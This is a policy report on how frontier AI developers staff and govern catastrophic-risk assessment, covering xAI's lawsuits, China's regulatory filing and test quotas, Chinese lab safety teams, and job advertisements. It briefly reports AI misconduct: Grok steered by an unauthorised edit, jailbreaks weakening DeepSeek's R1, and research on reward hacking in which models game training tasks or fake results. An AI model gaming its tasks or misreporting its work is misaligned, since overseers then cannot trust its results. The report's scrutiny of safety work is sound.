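In November 2026 the company laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, which calls the division SpaceX Super Intelligence. The cuts targeted video and image generation, not the people who assess catastrophic risks, so they are weak evidence about the framework. They do suggest that a risk owner from 2025 may by now have a different job or manager, or have left the company.

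Before SpaceX listed its shares in June, it had to warn investors about the risks of its business, and PC Gamer reports that these included Grok's "spicy" mode. It is unclear whether the filing mentions the staff who assess Grok. PC Gamer also reports that Grok had earlier brought up South African racial politics repeatedly. The explanation at the time was that "an unauthorised modification" had directed Grok's response on a political topic. If so, one person could change a public model's behaviour without approval, which is a basic failure of control. xAI's framework relies on instructions to the model as one of its safeguards, so it matters who can edit them.

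The allegations about safety staff come mainly from one former engineer, Devin Kim, who now heads a think tank on AI safety. He sued xAI and SpaceX in California in June 2026, claiming that xAI had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). According to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the complaint, Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained that xAI did not prioritize safety while developing Grok. He was worried that the model could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. After Grok compared itself to Hitler in July 2025, he worked on re-evaluating its political bias.

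Kim left in September 2025. On 20 August, xAI had promised in its framework that employees could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation. If his account is accurate, the promise didn't protect him, although he may have complained openly or before the framework existed. SB 53's protections began only in January 2026, so the court will presumably apply older employment law. It is also unclear whether Kim had a formal role in assessing catastrophic risks. The lawsuit is about how managers treated an engineer who raised concerns, and may reveal little about the people who ran the required tests.

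In October 2026 a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, testified at a New York City Council hearing about safety risks in Grok and about his dismissal, according to Kang (2026) in *xAI Safety*. If the engineer was Kim, the testimony publicized his claims further but does not independently support them.

New Mexico has separately sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the company ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). Such images fall outside the catastrophic risks in the framework. But the June version relies on "employee escalation" to detect serious incidents, which works only if managers act on what employees tell them.

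It is unclear how xAI has answered the specific claims by Kim and New Mexico, but its general account of itself is very different from theirs. In the June framework, xAI describes its AI as built with "rigorous safety and security at every stage of development", and in September it said that it tests biological and other risks before each release. Both statements could be true even if managers had punished Kim or ignored other employees, because they describe procedures rather than how the company treats people who object. Lawyers in the two lawsuits will probably ask who received the warnings and who had the authority to act on them.

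## Chinese developers: state filing, industry pledges and company disclosure

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad), Tencent and ByteDance do not appear to have published frontier safety frameworks. None of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025 came from mainland China, although Zhipu had promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the rules of eight developers, lists frameworks for five Western companies and none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu.

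Other rules partly fill the gap. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, its staff must test the model and submit the results to the state. Many developers have also signed industry pledges. Many people do this work, but they mostly check a chatbot's answers for banned content, and far fewer seem to check whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### The state filing, step by step

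China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company must assess and register any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes every major chatbot. The Measures commit the state to emphasising development and security equally. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces this formula to a 2014 speech by Xi Jinping.

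The detailed requirements come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It published them in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003, then developed them into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The figures below are from the 2024 document.

Staff start with the training data. They inspect a random sample by hand and screen a larger one automatically. If people label data for the model, the company has to divide the work so that nobody reviews labels in a task where they also wrote them. Staff then compile a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, along with 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. They draw samples from these banks, and the model has to reach the following marks:

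| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

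Under the last row, a company cannot pass with a model that refuses every question. The questions the model should answer cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

The smallest hand-checked samples contain 5,600 items in total. At two minutes each, one person could read them all in under five working weeks. The uplift study of Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite took far more work.

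A company can assess itself or hire an outside firm. An October 2023 draft of the document required three people to sign a self-assessment: the company's legal representative, a top manager or head of cybersecurity for the assessment as a whole, and a top manager or head of legal affairs for its legality. It is unclear whether the current standard keeps this rule. If it does, China requires personal signatures on the assessment, which California, New York and the EU do not. None of the roles named in the draft requires knowledge of biology.

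The company sends its report to the provincial office of the CAC, together with the test questions, a list of blocked keywords, the labelling rules and the user agreement. Officials there review the file and test the model with their own questions, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The CAC publishes the names of registered services (302 at the end of 2024) but not their assessments. A company that builds on another company's registered model usually goes through a lighter local procedure.

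Developers must also register their algorithms, using a form that covers the body responsible for algorithm security, including its head and staffing. Chinese officials therefore probably hold information about staff that no American or European law requires companies to report, though the people listed may work on recommendation feeds and content rules rather than frontier models. The public part of the register describes the algorithm and its purpose but not the staff.

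### How little of it concerns catastrophic risk

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences, violations of personal rights, and answers too inaccurate for specialised uses such as medicine. The questions a model must refuse come only from the first two groups. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes the country's political and ideological controls on generative AI as extensive, and the test quotas reflect the priority given to those controls.

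The document asks providers to pay attention to catastrophic risks from AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and from the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no questions, sample or pass mark for these risks.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sampled questions ask for help with a chemical weapon, and the model answers all 20 in useful detail. If the rest of its answers are fine, it scores 98 percent and passes easily. Under a frontier safety framework, those 20 answers would be the most important result. The separate refusal test might catch the problem, but only if its question bank included similar questions.

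The filing also assesses how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. A refusal of a dangerous question counts as a success, so staff have no reason to check whether the model could have answered it. Harrier's testers, by contrast, removed its refusal training to find out what the model could do. The Chinese approach makes some sense for a closed chatbot but much less for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, and most leading Chinese developers publish weights.

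The Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without filing anything. California's reporting rules also cover internal use. DeepSeek and Moonshot have to register their Chinese chatbots, but the assessment doesn't cover the model weights they publish for download.

Officials have paid more attention to severe risks since 2024, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025, with longer passages on open models and catastrophic risks. In an October commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the approach would depend on a highly effective evaluation system, since the government was trying to advance frontier safety without heavy regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging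 AI Risks* describes the regulator as having stopped rushing out new binding laws and kept its influence through TC260's updates. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, the same month the regulator flagged biological risks and loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

Binding rules have developed more slowly. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI that adds no legal requirements, and new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*). One reason may be that influential advisers don't see these risks as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of highly capable AI but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered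 it unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

State institutes also test models. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, published evaluations of two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. It rated nine of the fifteen medium risk and four lower, so the other two were presumably rated higher. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's reports anonymise most results. A developer would know that its model had done badly, but its users wouldn't, nor would anyone trying to find out whether the developer's staff had responded.

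### The 2024 pledge and the Seoul promise

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body with close links to CAICT. They promised to set up teams or structures responsible for safety, manage risks throughout a model's life, and red-team their models. They also made promises about data security, transparency and frontier safety research.

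The pledge is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the staffing paragraph of the Seoul commitments, and is arguably more concrete because it refers to teams. But a company can satisfy it with an existing content-safety department, and doesn't have to say how many people work there, who leads them or whether they can delay a release. The pledge also doesn't commit companies to publishing thresholds, which is the central promise of the Seoul commitments.

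In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped that more Chinese companies would join Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February, and so lay the groundwork for an international industry consensus. By the end of the year, even Zhipu's signature had not led to a framework.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum by a contributor to the paper of the same name, argues that Chinese companies neither test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them nor follow published safety policies. The claim about policies is hard to dispute, but the claim about testing goes further than the evidence allows, since companies may run such tests without publishing them. Events in 2026 have also made the testing claim less true.

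### A framework without a developer behind it

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese document of this kind, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in July 2025. Its structure resembles that of Western frameworks. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and it has six stages, from identifying risks to governing the whole process.

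The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can deploy a model in the green zone as usual. For a model in the yellow zone, it should strengthen safeguards and restrict access. For a model in the red zone, it should suspend deployment, development or both. Researchers at the laboratory applied the framework to recent Chinese and foreign models and put none of them in the red zone.

It offers developers a procedure, but none of the six appears to have adopted it. The laboratory builds its own models, but it can't order DeepSeek or Alibaba to withhold theirs, and neither company has to read the laboratory's test results before a launch. When its researchers put a model in the yellow zone, they are acting as outside assessors, whereas a Meta employee who did the same under Meta's framework would trigger an internal procedure.

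The framework could become more influential through national standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, now chairs a standards group on AI safety whose vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre, a police research institute and the state's centre for security evaluation. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. Days later, TC260 listed its priorities for the year, including the safety of AI agents, safety guardrails and a system for grading the security of AI applications. If a future standard set a testing threshold for how much a model may help with weapons, companies would need assessment staff with quite different skills from those of the people who do the filing today.

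### ByteDance's preparedness department

In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, created a unit called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness within Seed, the lab that builds the company's models. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), citing the newspaper The Paper, reports that Seed is the first frontier lab in China to have a preparedness department.

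Yan Lin leads the model safety and alignment department at ByteDance's Seed AI lab and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The staff come from Seed's Responsible AI team and, in part, from its Chat team. They will write rules for how models should behave, evaluate models, train them to follow the rules, build safeguards, and monitor risks. Their work covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among other risks.

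Yan therefore has the most clearly described job in this field at any Chinese developer. It resembles that of Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk and has the same drawbacks, since Yan reports to the head of the lab and the department will judge safeguards it built itself. Meta has published a procedure that gives its director a part in rating a model's risk, but ByteDance hasn't published one for Yan.

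ByteDance has not disclosed whether Seed's safety department takes part in reviews before a release, or whether it can demand further tests or suspend a feature. 郑 treats this as the central issue in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, and argues that Seed now needs to publish which models the evaluations cover, how outside tests enter the release process, and what happens to a launch when staff find a dangerous capability. Nothing public indicates whether Yan could stop a launch if the team found that a new model gave useful advice on producing a nerve agent, or would have to persuade Wu to stop it.

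ByteDance's Seed promised its safety department computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The commitment is unusually specific and would be generous at any company, because safety researchers often have to compete for computing time with the people training the next model. Outsiders can't check whether Seed keeps the promise, though a steady flow of large evaluations from the department would be a good sign. Seed also plans independent testing and cooperation with universities.

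Chinese model teams had mostly handled safety and alignment as part of company-wide security and compliance, according to 杨 (2026) in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, which also relays The Paper. The English reports on the announcement by AsiaOne, TechNode and Yicai Global leave this out. The arrangement fits the filing rules, since a developer whose main obligation is to satisfy the CAC will naturally employ people who know what the CAC wants and place them close to the legal team. A search for preparedness teams in China could therefore miss people who do some of the same work under another title.

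A compliance employee doesn't need access to a model's training to check that it refuses banned questions. But finding out what the model could do without its refusals requires the unprotected version, engineers and a lot of computing power, all of which the lab controls. Moving the work into Seed should make such tests easier but somewhat less independent.

In August, ByteDance had reportedly already set up another top-level unit, for AI data and safety, under former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. It is separate from Seed and at the same level in the hierarchy. The unit grew out of a data team from 2023, and almost all the tasks listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) involve finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating data. This could still matter for catastrophic risks, because leaving dangerous material out of a model's training can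 make the model less dangerous. To get hacking guides removed from the training data, Yan's department would presumably need Wang's help, and Yan and Wang have no common superior below ByteDance's top management.

The new rules on AI agents may have influenced ByteDance's timing. 郑 points out that in May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidance that requires agents to stay within the authority their users give them and calls for permission controls, attack detection and third-party evaluation. In June, Seed released a model designed for multi-step tasks, and Doubao had 382 million active users. These are strong reasons to hire people who can make agents follow instructions but weaker reasons to hire a virologist, so the share of the department that works on weapons could be small.

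### Moonshot and the hacking data

Ten days after the news about ByteDance, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still above the 33 percent scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

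It is the best public example of a Chinese developer doing what a frontier safety framework would require. Somebody measured a dangerous ability, concluded that it was too high for a model with downloadable weights, and accepted a less capable product. To give both figures, staff must have tested versions trained with and without the material. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the passage on hacking frank and unusual for a launch post, but notes that the rest is mostly a list of benchmark gains and that the post isn't a technical report.

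The released model scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Without the removal it would have scored 57.5 points higher, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Whether 81 percent is acceptable depends on what the test measures and what attackers can already do, and Moonshot has no published threshold to compare it with. A limit of 75 percent, for example, would have required Moonshot to remove more, while a limit of 85 percent would have let it remove less.

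Removing hacking material from the training data suits an open model better than filters or refusal training, because a model can't easily reproduce information it wasn't trained on. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base model as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later training. If Moonshot removed the material only from that later stage, K3.1 Pro may still retain what the base model learned about hacking. Attackers with enough computing power could also train the model on their own hacking data.

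The predecessor, Kimi K3, was already a concern. A joint British and American evaluation found it roughly equivalent to American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to Lawfare. The British AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot's decision partly addresses that warning, whether or not its staff had it in mind.

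Nobody outside the company can say who made the decision. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) attributes it to the start-up as a whole, and so does Constantin. It could have come from a safety team, from the engineers who choose the training data, or from Yang Zhilin, the founder and chief executive, since the company is small enough for him to decide such a question himself. State officials, who had been discussing the risks of open models for more than a year, may also have influenced it. China introduced new export controls on AI that same month, although Concordia AI doesn't expect these to end open releases.

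Moonshot first made the model available in its own apps and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it met this deadline. If the company had given an outside tester the weights early, the interval of about eleven days would have been long enough for a useful test of the hacking claims, though the EU's Code of Practice suggests a longer period for most risks.

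Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes using an automated red-teaming tool to try to get the model to break its rules, in categories that included chemical and biological weapons. Such tests measure how often a model refuses. For K3.1 Pro, the staff instead measured how good the model was at attacking, which is the harder and more informative question. There is no comparable public figure for K3.1 Pro on biology.

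### DeepSeek's late safety evaluation

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with open weights, in January 2025. It published a substantial safety evaluation in September, when a paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* with a long supplement. By then people had been downloading the model for eight months, so the evaluation can't have helped anyone outside the company when they first decided whether R1 was safe to use.

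The staff ran R1 through six public safety benchmarks and their own set of 1,120 questions in 28 categories. They also tested the model in 50 languages and tried thousands of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. They concluded that R1 by itself was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and considerably safer with DeepSeek's risk control system, which screens conversations on the company's service. They acknowledged that jailbreaks made R1 markedly less safe.

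The distinction between the bare model and the protected service matters because people who download R1 get only the bare model. DeepSeek advised them to add similar controls, which a careful business might do but an attacker would not.

The evaluation does not test for dangerous abilities. Its questions show whether R1 will produce harmful content, including some about weapons, but not whether that content would let a person do something they couldn't do before. The evaluation includes no uplift study and does not state what result would have kept the weights private. In the terms of Microsoft's or Meta's framework, DeepSeek's staff tested the safeguards but skipped the pre-mitigation risk rating.

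Chinese developers may have done more safety work than they have disclosed. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and hacking. The company didn't publish the results. If the report is right, DeepSeek had staff for at least part of this work, and its failing was withholding their findings rather than not testing.

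The *Nature* paper lists a very large group of authors but doesn't identify who approved R1's release or who could have stopped it. Liang Wenfeng, who founded and controls DeepSeek, presumably had the final say. More recently, the company's researchers have worked on reward hacking, in which a model learns to game its training tasks instead of doing them properly. Concordia AI covered their methods for AI agents in October 2026. Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control, but companies also have a commercial reason to fix it, because customers have little use for a coding agent that fakes its results.

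### Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent

Zhipu has the clearest obligation of the six because of its Seoul promise, but it has shown little evidence of meeting it. Its 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 includes a safety section based on SafetyBench. This is a multiple-choice test about matters such as ethics, privacy, bias and mental health, so a model could get a perfect score and still be very capable of helping someone make a pathogen.

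There are signs of more caution since then. Concordia AI's September 2026 newsletter reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. Giving some users access before others lets a developer watch for misuse and change its plans before the weights become public. It is unclear who at Zhipu decided when each stage ended, or which findings would have delayed the next one.

Alibaba is better documented, mainly through its ethics structure. In 2022 it set up a technology ethics committee under Cheng Li, then its chief technology officer, with outside experts as advisers. A research group, the Alibaba AI Governance Laboratory, works on content safety and alignment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* lists Alibaba's 2025 report on its alignment measures, red teaming and content screening tools among the main developments of that period.

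Committees like Alibaba's are partly a legal requirement. Since December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research have been required to have an ethics review committee of at least seven members, some from outside. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger people, also need a second review by experts. Regulators wrote more specific rules for AI in 2026, and CAICT may open a centre to provide reviews, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These committees could in principle do what an assessment team's superiors do elsewhere, since they have independent members and can refuse a project. But they review research proposals, usually before anyone knows how capable the finished model will be. It is unclear whether Alibaba's committee has ever considered the release of a Qwen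 model.

The evidence is thinnest for Tencent. Its Zhuque Lab looks for security flaws in AI systems and has published tools for finding them. Zhuque Lab and the team behind Tencent's Hunyuan model both contributed to a long report on the safety and ethics of large models, which Tencent's research institute published in January 2024. Tencent has not said publicly whether Zhuque Lab tests every version of Hunyuan, or whether anyone waits for its findings before a release.

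Alibaba, Tencent and, since January 2026, Zhipu are listed in Hong Kong, so they publish annual reports, and Zhipu published a prospectus before its listing. The exchange's rules require an annual account of environmental, social and governance matters, including how the board oversees them. Company reports are therefore a good place to look for the names of committees and the directors responsible, but not for assessment staff, because the rules contain nothing specific about testing AI models. A company can describe its ethics committee at length without mentioning the people who test whether its models can design a toxin.

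### Five to ten people per company

The only recent estimate of staff numbers, in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), is that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun, who run a training community for AI safety in China, also report from conversations with employees that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on improving capabilities, and that many people in the industry consider slowing development too costly.

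CMLKevin and Sun are in a position to know something about this, because students on their courses often work at the labs. But they present the figure as a rough estimate and don't explain how they reached it. They are also seeking funding and partners for a project that would place their own staff inside these companies, so a shortage supports their case. The figure probably leaves out the many more people who handle content rules and state filings.

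Even if the true number were twice as high, it would be small for the work. A team of ten covering biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control would have two or three people for each area, and they would have to assess every new model, when most of these companies release several a year. ByteDance planned to recruit ten researchers for its new department, at least twice the usual size of such a team by this estimate. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow. Two of the six companies gave that view some support in October, but the other four would have to hire, or at least disclose, much more before it described the industry as a whole.

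## What job advertisements and staff lists reveal

Meta and Microsoft have advertised jobs that involve work on their frontier safety frameworks, and xAI advertised a similar one in 2025. These advertisements show something about how the companies divide the work, but very little about how many people do it. Zhipu is the only one of these developers known to have given a figure for its safety staff.

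### How an advertisement can mislead

A job advertisement shows that a company wanted someone for a task at a certain time. For the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* They warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One listing might also lead to ten hires or none.

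Job titles are a poor guide to the work. xAI's *Senior Analyst* advertisement describes a post in "Safety Operations" that helps by "minimizing existential risks". The duties are content moderation, mainly acting on material that breaks the rules, handling appeals and labelling data. This analyst would specialise in child sexual exploitation. xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations* advertisement contains the same phrase. Anyone who searched for it would count both posts as work on catastrophic risk.

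The words "risk" and "evaluation" are similarly ambiguous. The person in xAI's *Security Engineer* post would assess risks and report on them to senior leadership, but these are mostly cybersecurity and compliance risks. Meta's *AI Research Scientist* (2026) post is on an Evaluations team that measures models' abilities to help decide which features to build. The preparedness team could find the results useful, but that isn't their main purpose.

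At Amazon the opposite mistake, overlooking relevant posts, is more likely. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* describes frontier-risk assessment as one of four phases of the company's "responsible AI" work, alongside pretraining, post-training and evaluation. A responsible-AI scientist at Amazon might therefore test whether models give help with weapons, or might never do so, and a search for "catastrophic risk" would miss the post either way.

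Job boards also copy listings and give them new dates. One copy of Meta's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* (2026) is dated 9 April and another 18 May. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* (2025) dates from July 2025 and appeared again in January 2026, perhaps because the company hadn't filled the post, the first hire had left, or the team was growing. A closed copy of this advertisement was still online in July 2026, as was xAI's closed listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)*.

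Job advertisements and staff lists mostly leave out contractors. Denain and Hutcheson counted 27 open roles at xAI for people who produce or label training data, and noted that other developers tend to outsource such work or hire for it less visibly. Contractors also do some of the testing. Amazon hired Nemesys Insights for its expert work on weapons, and a company that does this may never need to advertise for a biologist.

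### Advertisements from 2025 and 2026

The advertisements in the table below come from a few English-language web searches in early December 2026. Most are copies on job boards, and none has a date later than June 2026. The searches did not cover jobs at Chinese developers, so the table does not show whether those companies are hiring. ByteDance, for example, planned to recruit ten researchers for its new department.

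Meta's *Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness* (2026) comes closest to describing someone who administers a framework. The manager is to drive "AAISF-related commitments", presumably those in Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The manager would also draft safety assessments, control access to sensitive data on weapons, help plan the team's use of computing power, and work on "know your customer" checks, which help a company decide who may use a model's riskier abilities. This is mostly coordination, but without it the test results might not reach the officers in time for a launch.

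The preparedness engineers build the tests, which cover cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and Meta tells applicants that the results will directly inform launch decisions. Applicants need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and three years in machine learning. A background in biology, chemistry or security is preferred but not required. That is reasonable if specialists elsewhere design the questions, and Meta did use outside consultants for its biological work on Muse Spark Contemplating. But a team whose members all had only the minimum qualifications would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen was any good.

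Meta's description of the team closely resembles OpenAI's, down to the phrase about "tightly" connecting evaluations, internal red teaming and mitigations. Meta may have borrowed this wording along with the name "Preparedness", so the wording is weak evidence of how the team works day to day. According to OpenAI's advertisements for a threat modeler and for a researcher on self-improving AI, its Preparedness team also maintains the company's framework and sets targets for safeguards, tasks that Meta doesn't assign to its preparedness engineers.

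Microsoft names its framework in Microsoft AI's advertisement for a *Member of Futures Team (Frontier Risk & Alignment)*. The job is mainly for a researcher who writes papers and briefings, but one of its six duties is to "inform" technical evaluation, the framework and decisions about whether a model is ready for release. This person might influence what Microsoft tests for, but probably wouldn't run the tests. Microsoft lists the same duties on another site under the title *Technical Program Manager*, so the job could mistakenly be counted twice.

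Microsoft's March job advertisement, *Technical Program Manager* (2026), is for a manager who would set up safety and governance practices and report into a sub-team that supports Microsoft Superintelligence and the development of foundation models. Some of the staff who govern Microsoft's models therefore work close to the people who build them, though Microsoft's framework leaves the final decision to executives who may be further away.

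Two other kinds of job at Microsoft could contribute. According to an advertisement for a security researcher, the company's AI Red Team tests models before launch, and an advertisement for a more senior job on the team mentions "frontier harms". Microsoft uses models of each catastrophic risk to guide its red teaming, so members of the team may do work that the framework requires even if their job descriptions don't mention the framework. The company also sought people to train models to behave safely, in advertisements titled *Member of Technical Staff, AI Safety Post-Training* in 2025 and again in 2026 for its superintelligence team.

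None of the Amazon advertisements clearly concerns tests for catastrophic risk. The *Senior Applied Scientist, Artificial General Intelligence* post combines alignment, moderation and evaluation, while the *Applied Scientist II, Artificial General Intelligence* post supports responsible-AI work in general. The *Security Engineer, Artificial General Intelligence* post and a more senior security post are about securing models and the applications built on them. Without the two Nova papers, outsiders would have little reason to think that Amazon had a team for this work.

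xAI came closest in spring 2025, when xAI sought people for "Safety & Societal Impact" to develop evaluations, red-team its models and improve "our risk management framework". By July the company was looking for someone to build defences against misuse and misalignment, and xAI listed catastrophic misuse among the possible specialisms. The most recent safety post in the sample, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), is for Imagine, its image and video product, where the main dangers are probably quite different.

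| Post | Date | Team | Main work | Framework mentioned? | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Program Manager | 30 May 2026 | MSL Safety & Preparedness | Policy and coordination | Yes, as "AAISF" | Not stated |
| Meta: Research Engineer | 9 April 2026 | Preparedness | Capability testing | No | Not stated |
| Meta: AI Research Scientist | March and May 2026 | Safety Alignment | Safety training | No | Not stated |
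| Microsoft AI: Member of Futures Team | Undated | MAI Futures | Research and policy | Yes | Frontier Risk & Alignment sub-team |
| Microsoft: Technical Program Manager | 10 March 2026 | Responsible AI | Policy and coordination | Unclear | Sub-team supporting Microsoft Superintelligence |
| Microsoft: Security Researcher | 2026 | AI Red Team | Red teaming | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft: Member of Technical Staff | 8 March 2026 | MAI Superintelligence | Safety training | Unclear | Unclear |
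| Amazon: Senior Applied Scientist | 2025 | AGI | Alignment, moderation and evaluation | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI: AI Engineer and Researcher | Spring 2025 | Safety & Societal Impact | Capability testing and red teaming | Yes, in general terms | Unclear |
| xAI: Member of Technical Staff | 25 July 2025 | Safety (Security) | Safeguards and red teaming | Unclear | Unclear; "flat" structure |

Only two entries, both from Microsoft, show where a post sits in the hierarchy, and their reporting lines stop at a sub-team. None of these advertisements shows how many levels separate the testers from the person who approves a release.

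### One post and the six steps

Meta advertised a job on its Safety Alignment team under the title *AI Research Scientist*, which gives little idea of the work involved. Meta was already advertising the post in March 2026, and the listing appeared as new on another site in May. Meta wants someone to develop techniques that make models safer, prepare training data, and fine-tune models to follow the company's safety policies. The scientist would also build tools for evaluation and monitoring, work with product teams, and lead projects.

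None of these duties involves deciding which models the framework covers. The scientist would do some testing, but mainly to check whether a model follows Meta's policies, whereas the preparedness engineers have to find out what it can do.

The scientist's work is even less useful for the pre-mitigation rating, which ignores safeguards. It becomes important at the next step, when the two officers judge the residual risk. The scientist could supply the evidence for that judgement but has no stated role in making it.

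The post doesn't cover the checking step, since the scientist would be checking safeguards their own team had built. Results might appear in the published safety report, but writing it isn't one of the duties. So the post mainly supports one of the six steps, the judgement of residual risk, and contributes a little to testing. The preparedness engineer's duties cover more of the procedure, because they include building the tests and writing evaluation reports and model cards.

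The searches found ten Meta listings, or seven posts without duplicates. Only two of the seven, the program manager and the preparedness engineer, are clearly for work on the framework. The other five include a *Research Engineer* (2026) on AI trust, a data scientist who would measure both abuse by users and the behaviour of models, and a *Research Scientist Intern, AI, Cyber Security, Safety*, whose team develops safeguards to "unblock" ambitious products.

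### Staff pages and professional profiles

A mentor page can link a person to work that a company credits only to a team. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has a mentor page for a research scientist on the alignment team at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The scientist studies the psychology and character of models, and cites the section on open-ended behaviour in the Muse Spark safety report as an example of this work.

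The page confirms that alignment researchers contributed to the report, as the name of Meta's preparedness, red teaming and alignment team suggests. It does not show who tested whether Muse Spark could help with weapons. Student mentors are also an unrepresentative group, since they tend to do research they can discuss in public, and a pathogen specialist may have good reasons not to have such a page.

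Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, cover more people but are harder to interpret. xAI and Microsoft both use the title "Member of Technical Staff" for safety posts, so a search by title would not separate safety staff from colleagues who make models more capable. Some employees don't update their profiles for months after changing teams. Profiles could still help to establish a minimum headcount, for example if four people at the same company say they work on biological evaluations, but they can't rule out others.

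### Published headcounts

The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI developers on safety, asks them to name their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Zhipu answered "20~30" across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Zhipu named a single Safety Center with "10+" people.

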